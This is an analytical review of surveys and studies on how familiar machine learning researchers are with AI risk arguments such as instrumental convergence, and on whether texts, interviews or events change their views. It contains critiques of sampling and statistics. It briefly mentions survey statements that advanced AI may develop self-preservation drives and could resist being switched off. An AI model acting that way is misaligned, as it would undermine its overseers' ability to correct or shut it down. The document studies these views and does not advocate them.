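Only the alignment problem and instrumental convergence are steps in the core argument for AI risk. Scalable oversight is a possible remedy, and coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, about what goal to give an AI. Someone could understand the argument without knowing either of the last two, so the 8% figure for coherent extrapolated volition mostly shows how few participants had read MIRI's older work.

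Field also asked about ordinary machine learning terms, and many participants knew these very well. One of the harder ones was the Markov random field, a model of how neighbouring variables, such as the pixels in a picture, depend on one another. He concluded that expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily bring expertise in AI safety, and quoted the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's argument that most AI researchers specialise in a single branch. The gap in familiarity supports this, but it also depends on which terms Field chose. Students can learn about Markov random fields in a university course, whereas coherent extrapolated volition comes from a small community with its own vocabulary.

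Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Russell's 2014 passage describes instrumental convergence without using the name, and Gates called it "instrumental incentives". One of Gates's interviewees could have argued about the idea in 2022 and truthfully told Field two years later that they had never heard of "instrumental convergence".

The participants' other answers suggest that the idea had spread further than the name. When asked whether "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, 51% agreed. Even if that included everyone who knew the term at least a little (37% of the sample), at least 14% of the sample, about 16 people, expected such drives although they had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

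But those 16 or more people did not necessarily accept instrumental convergence. A drive that emerges "spontaneously" sounds more like an instinct than a means to a goal, and someone could expect such a drive because they imagine intelligent machines will resemble animals. Conversely, a careful reader of Bostrom, who avoided the word "drive", might accept instrumental convergence but disagree with Field's statement.

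### Correcting the 21% figure

Field reports in his results that 21% of participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but in the abstract he describes the same 21% as the share who "had heard of" it. The abstract's wording does not fit his results. If only 21% had heard of the term, 79% would have chosen the lowest point on the scale, but only 63% chose either of the lowest two.

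In numbers of people, the answers were roughly as follows.

| Answer | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know it well or a fair amount | 23 | 21% |
| Know a little | 18 | 16% |
| Never heard of it, or only heard of it | 70 | 63% |

The 41 people in the first two rows had all heard of the term, so at least 37% of respondents had. Anyone among the other 70 who chose "heard of it" also counts. If half of those 70 chose it, the share would be 68%, more than three times the figure in the abstract. The discussion contains the same error about coherent extrapolated volition, where 8% is again the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

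The mistake has continued to circulate. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (April 2026), an opinion column, reported that only 21% of the experts "had even heard" of instrumental convergence. A few paragraphs later, it stated that "Only 21% of AI researchers have heard of instrumental convergence", as if Field had surveyed the whole profession. The column also described the paper as peer-reviewed in the journal *AI and Ethics*, which may lead readers to trust the number more.

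The column used the figure to argue that most researchers build more capable systems without engaging with the safety literature. The corrected figures support a milder version of this argument, because most participants said they knew next to nothing about the term, but many of them may have come across it.

### How far the results apply to other researchers

With 111 answers, the 63% has a sampling error of about 9 points either way, or a range of 54% to 72%. This accounts only for chance, as if Field had picked 111 experts at random and all of them had answered.

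About nine in ten of the 1,090 people asked did not answer. The share of the 1,090 who were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence could therefore be anywhere from 6% (70 people), if all the nonrespondents knew it at least a little, to 96% (1,049 people), if none of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where between them the true figure lies.

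Field suspected that experts already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. If so, 63% is too low an estimate of the share unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The ten safety researchers in the sample probably lower it too. If all ten knew the term well or fairly well, only 13 of the other 101 participants (13%) did, and 69% were unfamiliar with it. A reasonable guess is that at least two thirds of people working in machine learning in 2024 did not know the term, though they may have known the idea.

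The figure for the alignment problem suggests that this term had become better known since 2022. Even with ten safety researchers excluded, about 42% of Field's participants would have known it well or fairly well. Two years earlier, only about 37% of the conference authors Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. The two samples differ too much for an exact comparison. The word "alignment" had also become common after ChatGPT as a name for making chatbots helpful and polite, so some participants who rated their knowledge highly may have had that meaning in mind.

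### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field found that participants' beliefs formed two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool:

- Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives.
- People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.
- We can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly.

In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent:

- Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.
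- Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Participants' beliefs also varied with when they thought people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who wanted more powerful and general systems as fast as possible held very different technical beliefs from those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. Field concluded that some disagreements about safety come from deeper differences over what AI is.

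Beliefs can form clusters, as they do in Field's survey, without people dividing neatly into camps. About 78% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 39% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals, so at least 18 people, around one in six, must have agreed with both. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economics paper on scenarios of existential risk and growth, overstates the result when it credits Field with identifying "two polarized camps".

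That combination is consistent, because Field's statement about catastrophic risks doesn't say what would cause them and so covers the misuse of a tool.

The clusters may reflect how dangerous participants think AI is more than what they think it is. About 57% of participants agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If participants disagreed mainly about whether AI will be a mere tool, those who expected tools should have been much less likely to agree. But Field found that answers to this question had little to do with participants' other beliefs.

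### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggested that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with its premises, since the participants who knew the terms least were also the least concerned. Most participants thought researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, which he took as a sign that they did not reject the whole subject.

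Field's main evidence is a set of correlations. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared is about 0.05). With 111 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40. The relationship is probably real, but Field overstates it when he calls the two "strongly correlated" in his conclusion. He also compared several terms with several statements, and a few such comparisons can look significant by chance.

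Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

However, the groups who knew the terms are very small. The 15% is about four of 26 people, and the 29% is about seven of 23. The gap for scalable oversight is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for instrumental convergence is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

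The ten safety researchers could account for much of this. If all ten knew the term "scalable oversight" and none of them thought we can always turn AI off, then without them, four of the remaining 16 participants who knew the term agreed, or 25%. The gap with the less familiar participants would shrink from 26 points to 16.

The safety researchers could even account for the whole correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated. In a hypothetical example, the other 101 participants average 2 out of 5 for familiarity and 3 out of 5 for agreement, with a typical spread of 1.1 points on each and no relationship between the two. The ten safety researchers all give 5 for familiarity, and half of them disagree that the risks are overstated while the other half strongly disagree. The correlation for all 111 is then −0.24, although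 learning about instrumental convergence makes no difference to anyone outside the safety group. Repeating Field's calculations without the safety researchers would show how closely this example matches the survey.

The same reasoning could be used against people who worry about AI. Field found that concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. A sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, and that they need a course in machine learning. Few safety researchers would accept that inference from such a small difference, and Field's own inference has the same weakness.

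Participants' written answers also show that some of the scepticism was considered disagreement. Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk and published a selection of the replies. One participant argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another thought the danger lay in slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world, rather than in rogue AI. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" would not address either objection, though learning the full argument might.

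Other replies do support Field. One participant said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. That participant either had the wrong argument in mind or was correcting the public, as some of the 2016 respondents may have been. The selected replies can't show how common either kind of scepticism was.

### Familiarity and concern in four surveys

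Field's result is easier to judge beside the earlier studies, each of which measured familiarity and concern in a different way.

| Study | Measure of familiarity | Measure of concern | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Self-rated familiarity with AI safety research, broadly defined | Wanting that research to have higher priority | Weakly positive or none |
| Gates, 2022 | Having heard of AI alignment | Calling the alignment argument valid | Just over 60% of those who had heard of it, against a little over half of the others |
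| ESPAI, 2023 | Thought given to smarter-than-human machines | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Higher among people who had thought more |
| Field, 2024 | Self-rated knowledge of instrumental convergence | Disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated | Weakly positive |

More familiar people were somewhat more concerned in every study, which makes it less likely that Field's result is due to chance. But the correlation was weak wherever the published figures allow an estimate. The 2019 regression implies a correlation of roughly 0.12, and Gates's percentages imply one of less than 0.1. Field's is 0.23 after its sign is reversed to match the others. Even in his survey, other causes account for about 95% of the variation in participants' answers, including real disagreement and the coarseness of a five-point scale.

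Field's correlation may be higher because he asked about a more specialised term. People who know "instrumental convergence" are more likely than people who know "AI safety" in the broad sense of 2019 to have spent time among those who worry about losing control of AI. The difference could also be chance, since the interval around Field's correlation easily includes 0.12.

None of the four studies shows that familiarity causes concern, since the concern may have come first. *The Economics of p(doom)* states that Field "shows" that experts disagree partly because their exposure to safety arguments differs. Field wrote only that unfamiliarity "may" explain some of the scepticism.

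People who seek out the subject can differ widely from researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The median among researchers answering a very similar question in the 2023 ESPAI was 5%. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in wording and answer format, and from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The audience was also not a sample of AI researchers.

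Even so, nothing said at the event could have caused those estimates. If a survey had drawn half its sample from that audience and half from ESPAI's respondents, attendance would have predicted concern extremely well before anyone had heard a speaker. The attendees might have become worried through earlier reading, so the comparison can't show whether exposure or concern came first. To separate the two, a researcher has to control who receives an argument and measure their views before and after. Field tried to do this with the short texts in the same survey, but the texts had little visible effect.

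## Whether a text, a conversation or a debate changes researchers' views

### The follow-up to the 2022 interviews

Five to six months after the interviews of early 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had "a lasting effect" on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. After reminders, 82 people replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

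Non-response bias is hardly a concern, because even if the four people who didn't reply had all given the same answer about their beliefs, the 51% would have become 49% or 53%. The eleven people Gates didn't email were probably those whose transcripts Gates had published, a group that included the five recommended experts. The 51% therefore describes ordinary conference authors, or at least those willing to give an interview.

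What changed is much less clear. A researcher could answer yes because they now worried about AI, because they had learned that alignment research exists, or because the conversation had convinced them that the worries were far-fetched. Gates admitted that the lasting effects were hard to know, but was reassured by some people's optional notes, which suggested that the question meant something to many of them.

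The new actions are just as hard to identify. None of the 11 potentially interested people who replied were among the 12 who acted. Gates found this strange, and guessed that an action might be something like getting a colleague involved. But even if interest and action were unrelated, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing no overlap. The share of people who acted, also 15%, does not measure how many took up alignment research.

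During the interviews, Gates had also asked 58 of the 97 people whether they had changed their mind about anything. Twenty-four said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Those who said yes were 41% of the people asked, but Gates tended to skip people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. The 24 are only 25% of all interviewees.

People who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a Spearman correlation of 0.49 across 50 people (*p* = 0.0004). None of the people who said they had not changed their mind reported a new action later. Gates concluded that asking people whether they changed their mind is a useful check on whether a conversation has had any effect. That seems reasonable, though part of the correlation may come from people who like to give a friendly interviewer an encouraging answer both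 times.

People's acceptance of the two risk arguments did not predict whether they reported a lasting effect, and neither did their views on when general AI would arrive. If the interviews had mainly worked by persuading people of the core risk case, those who accepted the arguments should have reported lasting effects more often. People new to AI safety may have been more affected than others, but Gates found this hard to tell.

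The main weakness of the follow-up is that researchers had to judge how their own beliefs had changed and report it to the person who had argued with them. In the email, Gates could have repeated the original question about the alignment argument and compared each answer with the one in the transcript. A group of similar researchers who had not yet been interviewed would have shown how much opinions shift over six months without an interview.

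### Eight texts and talks, rated by 28 researchers

In late 2022, Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study with about 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences (*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 2022). The participants all went through the same eight texts and talks in the same order. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

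Some of the material came from machine learning researchers addressing their colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The rest was Gates's talk on the 2022 interviews and pieces by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who are well known among people already concerned about AI risk. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and a range marks pieces that Gates and Burns grouped together.

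| Material | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
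| Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6–7 | No rank | 4–7 |
| Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine learning researchers. In their comments, readers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear.

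With only eight items, it is hard to separate the effect of the author from the effect of the content. Gates is not an AI researcher, but her talk about what AI researchers think came second overall. Christiano had published at NeurIPS, yet readers liked his talk less than most of the other items. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* suggested separating the two effects by showing people the same articles under different authors' names. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be the time and money to test it.

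The fixed order causes a similar problem. Readers may find Carlsmith's argument repetitive after several others, but startling if they read it first. Shuffling the order would have balanced these effects across readers.

The ratings also have little to do with persuasion, since an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Several commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. His main point is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which many researchers can accept without accepting any part of the core case for AI risk.

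One commenter drew the gloomier conclusion that researchers like AI safety arguments that leave out AI safety. Gates's talk is a counterexample, since it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. But that ranking may be biased, because the readers had been emailing with Gates, who had not yet paid them, and could easily guess that Gates and Burns supported safety work. Gates thought this had made little difference, because the readers were happy to be critical in their written comments.

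Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each piece had changed the reader's mind, so their ranking can't show whether the popular pieces were the persuasive ones. A commenter guessed that the typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but would learn from Gates's talk that alignment research exists and what the basic arguments are. Another replied that uncontroversial posts might lead researchers to work out the risks for themselves. Both guesses are plausible and consistent with the ratings.

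### Field's random assignment to four passages

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured opinions before and after reading. His participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a passage that took under five minutes, and rated the statements again. Software randomly gave each person one of four passages:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, summarising the alignment problem
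- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning about technology that concentrates on fields other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a news article from the magazine *WIRED* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention general AI or existential risk and served as the control

The study assigned the readings at random, which is a major improvement on both earlier studies. If the people who read Russell's passage had become more worried than those who read the news article, the passage would therefore have been the likely cause.

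Field found that the reading had no significant effect on people's views. Among the 87 who continued past it, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned about them rose slightly. Responses to the four passages were similar. Field took this as evidence that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggested that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs.

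A simpler explanation is that the groups were too small. The 87 participants were divided among four passages, so each group had about 22 people, enough to detect only a large effect.

Before the reading, responses to the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated had a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1.19 points. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, which is plausible when they are only minutes apart, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. The difference in average change between two groups of 22 then has a standard error of 0.75 × √(2/22), or about 0.23 points.

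For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.63 points. Few people would expect five minutes of reading to produce a difference that large, since more than six in ten of Russell's readers would have to move a full step, for example from "agree" to "neutral", while the readers of the news article stayed where they were.

If Russell's passage had moved one reader in four by a full step, an impressive result for a short text, Field's experiment would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. For a four-in-five chance, he would have needed about 140 readers per passage, or 560 in all. At his survey's completion rate, he would have had to invite about 7,000 people. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses in 2023, so a survey of that size would have more than enough respondents for the experiment.

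Combining all four groups gives a more sensitive test of whether the 87 people changed their ratings at all, one that can detect an average shift of about a quarter of a point. But that test can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of answering the same questions twice, and it includes people who read nothing about existential risk. Joy's essay is also a poor test of the core case for AI risk, because it is mostly about other technologies. Perhaps only about 22 people read a summary of the alignment argument and then rated the statements again.

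Dropout at this stage may also have weakened the randomisation. If an irritating passage drove away the sceptics who received it, the remaining readers would look more concerned than the other groups even if nobody had changed their mind. Field measured opinions only immediately after the reading, so he could not have detected an effect that took weeks to develop, or known whether an immediate one would last.

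Participants also rated how plausible and convincing their passage was, and Russell's scored highest. Some of the written criticism closely resembles comments Gates and Burns had received. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" without evidence, and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. Field concluded that participants generally preferred passages backed by experts to alarming scenarios or media pieces, but only slightly.

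### A public event at Harvard in 2026

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

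*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the anonymous surveys that 89 of them completed before and after the event. These 89 chose one of seven ranges for the probability of human extinction or disempowerment, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The abstract reports a larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median could not have risen by less.

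How far people moved depended strongly on how much they had already heard or read about the argument.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer (Spearman correlation −0.38, *p* < 0.001), and it makes sense that people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. If machine learning researchers responded the same way, first exposure would have the most effect on the many who have never heard of alignment.

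However, this self-selected audience is a poor guide to how researchers would respond. Even those who knew little about the argument began with estimates about as high as everyone else's. Many of them apparently found the conclusion plausible already, and Soares was adding to that belief. A speaker at a machine learning conference would face a much more sceptical audience.

It is also unclear whether the audience contained many machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and the survey had no question about people's fields. The "experts" were people who said they knew the risk arguments at expert level, which doesn't require knowing how to build AI systems. A researcher who has never heard the argument may still have technical objections that a layperson would not.

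The event also had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because others in the room seemed to expect it, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the average rise would be too large. Kestin and Soares acknowledged most of these problems. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper.

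Even so, the event probably changed some answers. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved in the same direction, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. An hour of argument and discussion is also a much stronger test than Field's five minutes of reading. The results don't show whether the change lasted, because Kestin and Soares didn't survey the audience again.

### Liking, reported change and measured change

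A researcher can like a text, say it affected them and still give the same risk estimate as before. For example, an interviewer might persuade a researcher who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% that a capable system could resist being switched off. If she still expects engineers to notice the problem in time, she might truthfully report a lasting effect on her beliefs six months later and still put the risk at 5%. Another researcher might hate Carlsmith's talk for being too philosophical but go from 1% to 5% because he can't find the flaw in it.

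People's views can therefore change even when their probability estimates don't. At Harvard, more people kept the same estimate than changed it, but average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Somebody who moves from a guess of 50% to a considered 50% has learned something. Asking people to explain the argument before and after would detect this learning, but none of the four studies did so.

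Self-reports can instead exaggerate a change. The 51% in Gates's follow-up is much more encouraging than Field's result but doesn't contradict it. Gates's interviewees had up to an hour of conversation tailored to their objections and could report any effect, while Field's participants spent a few minutes with a fixed text and showed a change only if their answers moved on a particular scale.

Favourable reactions to an argument, such as Russell's from 2014, reveal little about whether it persuades researchers. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said Russell's argument pointed at a very important problem, Gates and Burns's readers ranked it in the middle of their list, and Field's participants found it the most convincing of their four passages. Only Field checked whether researchers changed their opinions after reading it, and he had about 22 readers.

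## What applications to AI safety courses and fellowships show

Gates, who carried out the 2022 interviews, later founded Arkose, a non-profit that introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety in one-to-one calls. Arkose and several courses and fellowships have published some of what they learned about the people who came to them. These records could reveal more than a survey, because someone who talks to a researcher for half an hour or marks her essay can find out what she knows without relying on her own rating of it.

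Evidence from applications is limited because people who sign up for a call or course on AI safety differ from those who don't, often in how much they already know about the subject.

### Arkose's calls with conference authors

Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research close to the person's field, and suggested jobs, grants or contacts.

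Most calls began with an unsolicited email to someone with a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Shortly before closing, Arkose published an assessment of what these roughly 180 people had known about AI safety beforehand. Arkose judged that 46% had known nothing about it and that another 25% had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject. The remaining 29%, about 50 people, presumably knew more.

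Arkose made these judgements itself after the calls, so they don't depend on self-ratings. But it could easily have mistaken a researcher who mostly listened for a beginner. Arkose also gave the figures while appealing for donations, partly on the grounds that it reached people new to the field.

Arkose's 46% can't be compared with the 24% of Gates's interviewees who had not heard of AI safety in early 2022, because Arkose assessed what people knew and Gates's figure reflects only whether they had heard the term.

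The other calls came from referrals and direct applications, including people sent by the MATS fellowship and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These people were generally more familiar with AI safety, so even among one organisation's calls, how much researchers knew depended on how they had come to Arkose. The calls also provide little evidence about researchers in Asia. Arkose had location data for just over half of its calls, and only 17 of those were with people outside the United States, Britain and Europe.

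### Courses for people who are already interested

ML Safety Scholars was a ten-week online course that the Center for AI Safety ran in the summer of 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that more than 450 people applied, just over 100 got in and 63 graduated.

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Figures for its summer 2026 applicants come from an unsigned analysis on a separate website, which includes MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. ARENA is a five-week programme in London that teaches technical skills for safety research. About 370 people applied for its January–February 2026 course.

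| Programme | People | Knowledge or experience beforehand | Machine learning background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | 63 graduates | 66% had read a book on AI safety; 29% had completed an introductory course or reading group | 34% had taken a university course; 26% had used it in a job |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 applicants | Average of about 69 out of 100 for matching a reference ranking of AI risks | Mixed; the fellowship is open to many fields |
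| ARENA, early 2026 | 29 participants | Self-ratings of technical skills only | Average self-rating of 6.2 out of 10 for the basics of neural networks |

The ML Safety Scholars are the only group in the table whose figures directly indicate familiarity with the core risk case, since a person who has read a book on AI safety has very probably encountered it. But nearly twice as many of them had read such a book as had taken a university course in machine learning, the reverse of what one would expect at a conference such as NeurIPS. Woodside had advertised the course on the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum and through effective altruism groups, and 90% of the graduates already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety.

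MATS asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. The score is therefore closer to a measure of agreement than of knowledge. An applicant who knows the core risk case thoroughly but considers misuse more urgent could lose points for disagreeing. Applicants also had a reason to appear to agree, and one who had never thought about the case could gain points by guessing which order a safety fellowship would favor.

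MATS also asked applicants which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, which would have been more useful here, but the form swapped two sets of follow-up questions. People who ticked "research program" saw the questions about courses, and people who ticked "structured course" saw those about research programmes. The details of who had taken which course are therefore unreliable for anyone who did not tick both.

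ARENA's surveys cover subjects such as reinforcement learning, but not whether participants knew the risk case on arrival. Most probably did, because ARENA advertises in a few narrow channels to reach people with some familiarity with AI safety. ARENA reports asking an earlier group of 27 much the same questions in September 2025, but both groups took part well after ChatGPT's release. The ML Safety Scholars figures come from one summer before the release and Arkose's calls all took place after it, but comparing them would mean comparing undergraduates from effective altruism groups with published researchers who had answered a cold email.

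Applicant numbers are an even poorer guide. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports 461 applicants, and MATS (2026) reports 2,203 three years later. Interest in the fellowship clearly grew, but the fellowship also grew, from 15 mentors to about 100, and a larger programme attracts more applicants even if nobody new has heard the argument. About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. MATS also invites people from policy, economics and biology as well as machine learning.

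### From applicants to the whole field

Suppose that 90% of a programme's applicants know the core argument for AI risk, and that researchers who know it are 20 times as likely to apply as those who don't. Then only about 31% of the field knows it.

For example, suppose 310 of the 1,000 researchers in a field know the argument. If 20% of them apply to a programme, that makes 62 applicants. If 1% of the other 690 apply, that adds about 7. About 90% of the applicants would then know the argument, compared with 31% of the field.

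The general rule uses odds, the number of people who know the argument divided by the number who don't. The odds in the field equal the odds among applicants divided by the ratio of the application rate among people who know the argument to the rate among those who don't. Here the odds among applicants are 90 to 10, or 9, and the ratio is 20, so the odds in the field are 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. The share of the field that knows the argument is therefore 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%.

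| How many times as likely to apply if they know the argument | Share of the field that knows it, if 90% of applicants do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 8% |

A ratio of 100 is plausible, because hardly anyone gives up a summer to work on a problem they have never heard of. No programme can calculate its own ratio from its applications alone, because it would also need to know what share of non-applicants know the argument. A survey of non-applicants could measure that share, but it would also make the application data unnecessary.

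Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the share of the field that knows the argument rose from 31% to 40% in a year, awareness among applicants could still fall. This would happen if the programme began advertising at machine learning conferences, and people who know the argument went from being 20 times as likely to apply as those who don't to only 5 times as likely. The share of applicants who know the argument would then drop from 90% to 77%, and anyone who saw only the applications would conclude that awareness in the field was declining.

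Participants are usually even less representative of the field than applicants, because staff and mentors select them. In the summer 2026 round, MATS mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of risk-ranking scores, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. This doesn't prove that mentors chose people for their views, since applicants with high scores may also have been better researchers. Either way, the fellows probably agreed with MATS about AI risk more than applicants as a whole did.

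Even the direction of the bias is uncertain in Arkose's case. Arkose sought people with little experience of AI safety, because it thought a call would make the most difference to them, and this would make the field look less informed than it is. But it also ranked its contacts by how interested it expected them to be and started at the top of the list. Only 2.3% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been curious because they had already heard something. The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% when Arkose moved further down the list, though it also attributed the drop to its switch to a British director, who was harder for Americans to reach during working hours.

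If people with little or no knowledge were twice as likely as others to end up on a call, 45% of the conference authors Arkose could have called knew more than vague arguments. If they were half as likely, 17% did. These ratios are modest compared with the 20 in the example above, yet the resulting estimates span most of the plausible range.

### What people know before and after teaching

A programme has an advantage over a survey team because it can require its participants to do some work. Halfway through the research phase in 2023, every MATS scholar had to write a plan explaining which danger from AI motivated their research and how the research would reduce it. Rocket and colleagues report that a staff member and seven alumni marked the plans against a set of criteria. This comes much closer than any self-rating to testing whether people can state an argument for AI risk. But the scholars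 had already had weeks of training and could choose which danger to write about. Setting the same task on the first day would have shown what they knew on arrival.

The first day would also be a good time to find out which terms people know but misstate. An application form could ask for a paragraph on the alignment problem, and markers could count how many applicants described it as making chatbots polite. Such answers are becoming less reliable because applicants can ask a chatbot to write them. MATS (2026) already includes estimates of how much of each application an AI wrote, and recommends a clearer policy on AI use. A live call avoids most of this problem. Before explaining the argument, Arkose's staff could have asked each researcher to explain it and written down the answer.

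A form could also ask where applicants first came across the argument, which may not be where they heard about the programme. Someone who found ARENA on the 80,000 Hours job board may have met the argument years earlier in a novel, a lecture or a debate with a colleague. The answers would show which routes lead people to take the argument seriously, though not how researchers in general come across it.

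Taking a course is weak evidence that someone learned its contents. Before the research phase in 2023, MATS offered its scholars four discussion sessions on an alignment course. About 25% attended none and about 15% attended all four, partly because some mentors had told their scholars to prioritize other reading. Among the ML Safety Scholars, those who had already completed an introductory safety course or reading group did not get significantly better grades than the others. Much of the Scholars' course was about machine learning itself, so prior reading on safety may not have helped.

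Most programmes measure what people have learned by asking them. The MATS scholars of 2023 rated the breadth of their AI safety knowledge 1.75 points higher on a 10-point scale by the end of the programme. Some ARENA participants pointed out in 2025 that such comparisons can understate learning, because people discover during a course how little they knew before it. For example, a participant might rate herself 6 at the start and 7 at the end, but by then think she should have started at 3. Her recorded gain would be one point, although by her later standard she gained four.

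In 2026 ARENA therefore asked its participants how accurately they had rated themselves five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. If the errors were also of similar size, they would largely cancel out in the group's average, though individual ratings would still be unreliable. Errors might not cancel out when people rate their understanding of the arguments for AI risk, because someone who has misunderstood instrumental convergence may never find out, whereas someone who can't code a neural network finds out quickly.

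In an anonymous exit survey, 44 of the 63 ML Safety Scholars who finished the course said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. All 63 answered, because they had to confirm that they had completed the survey before receiving the last of their stipend. But another 41 students had dropped out, so the 44 are only 42% of those who started. Most of the reasons these students gave for leaving concerned time, health, family or difficulty with the work, and some of them may well have been persuaded too.

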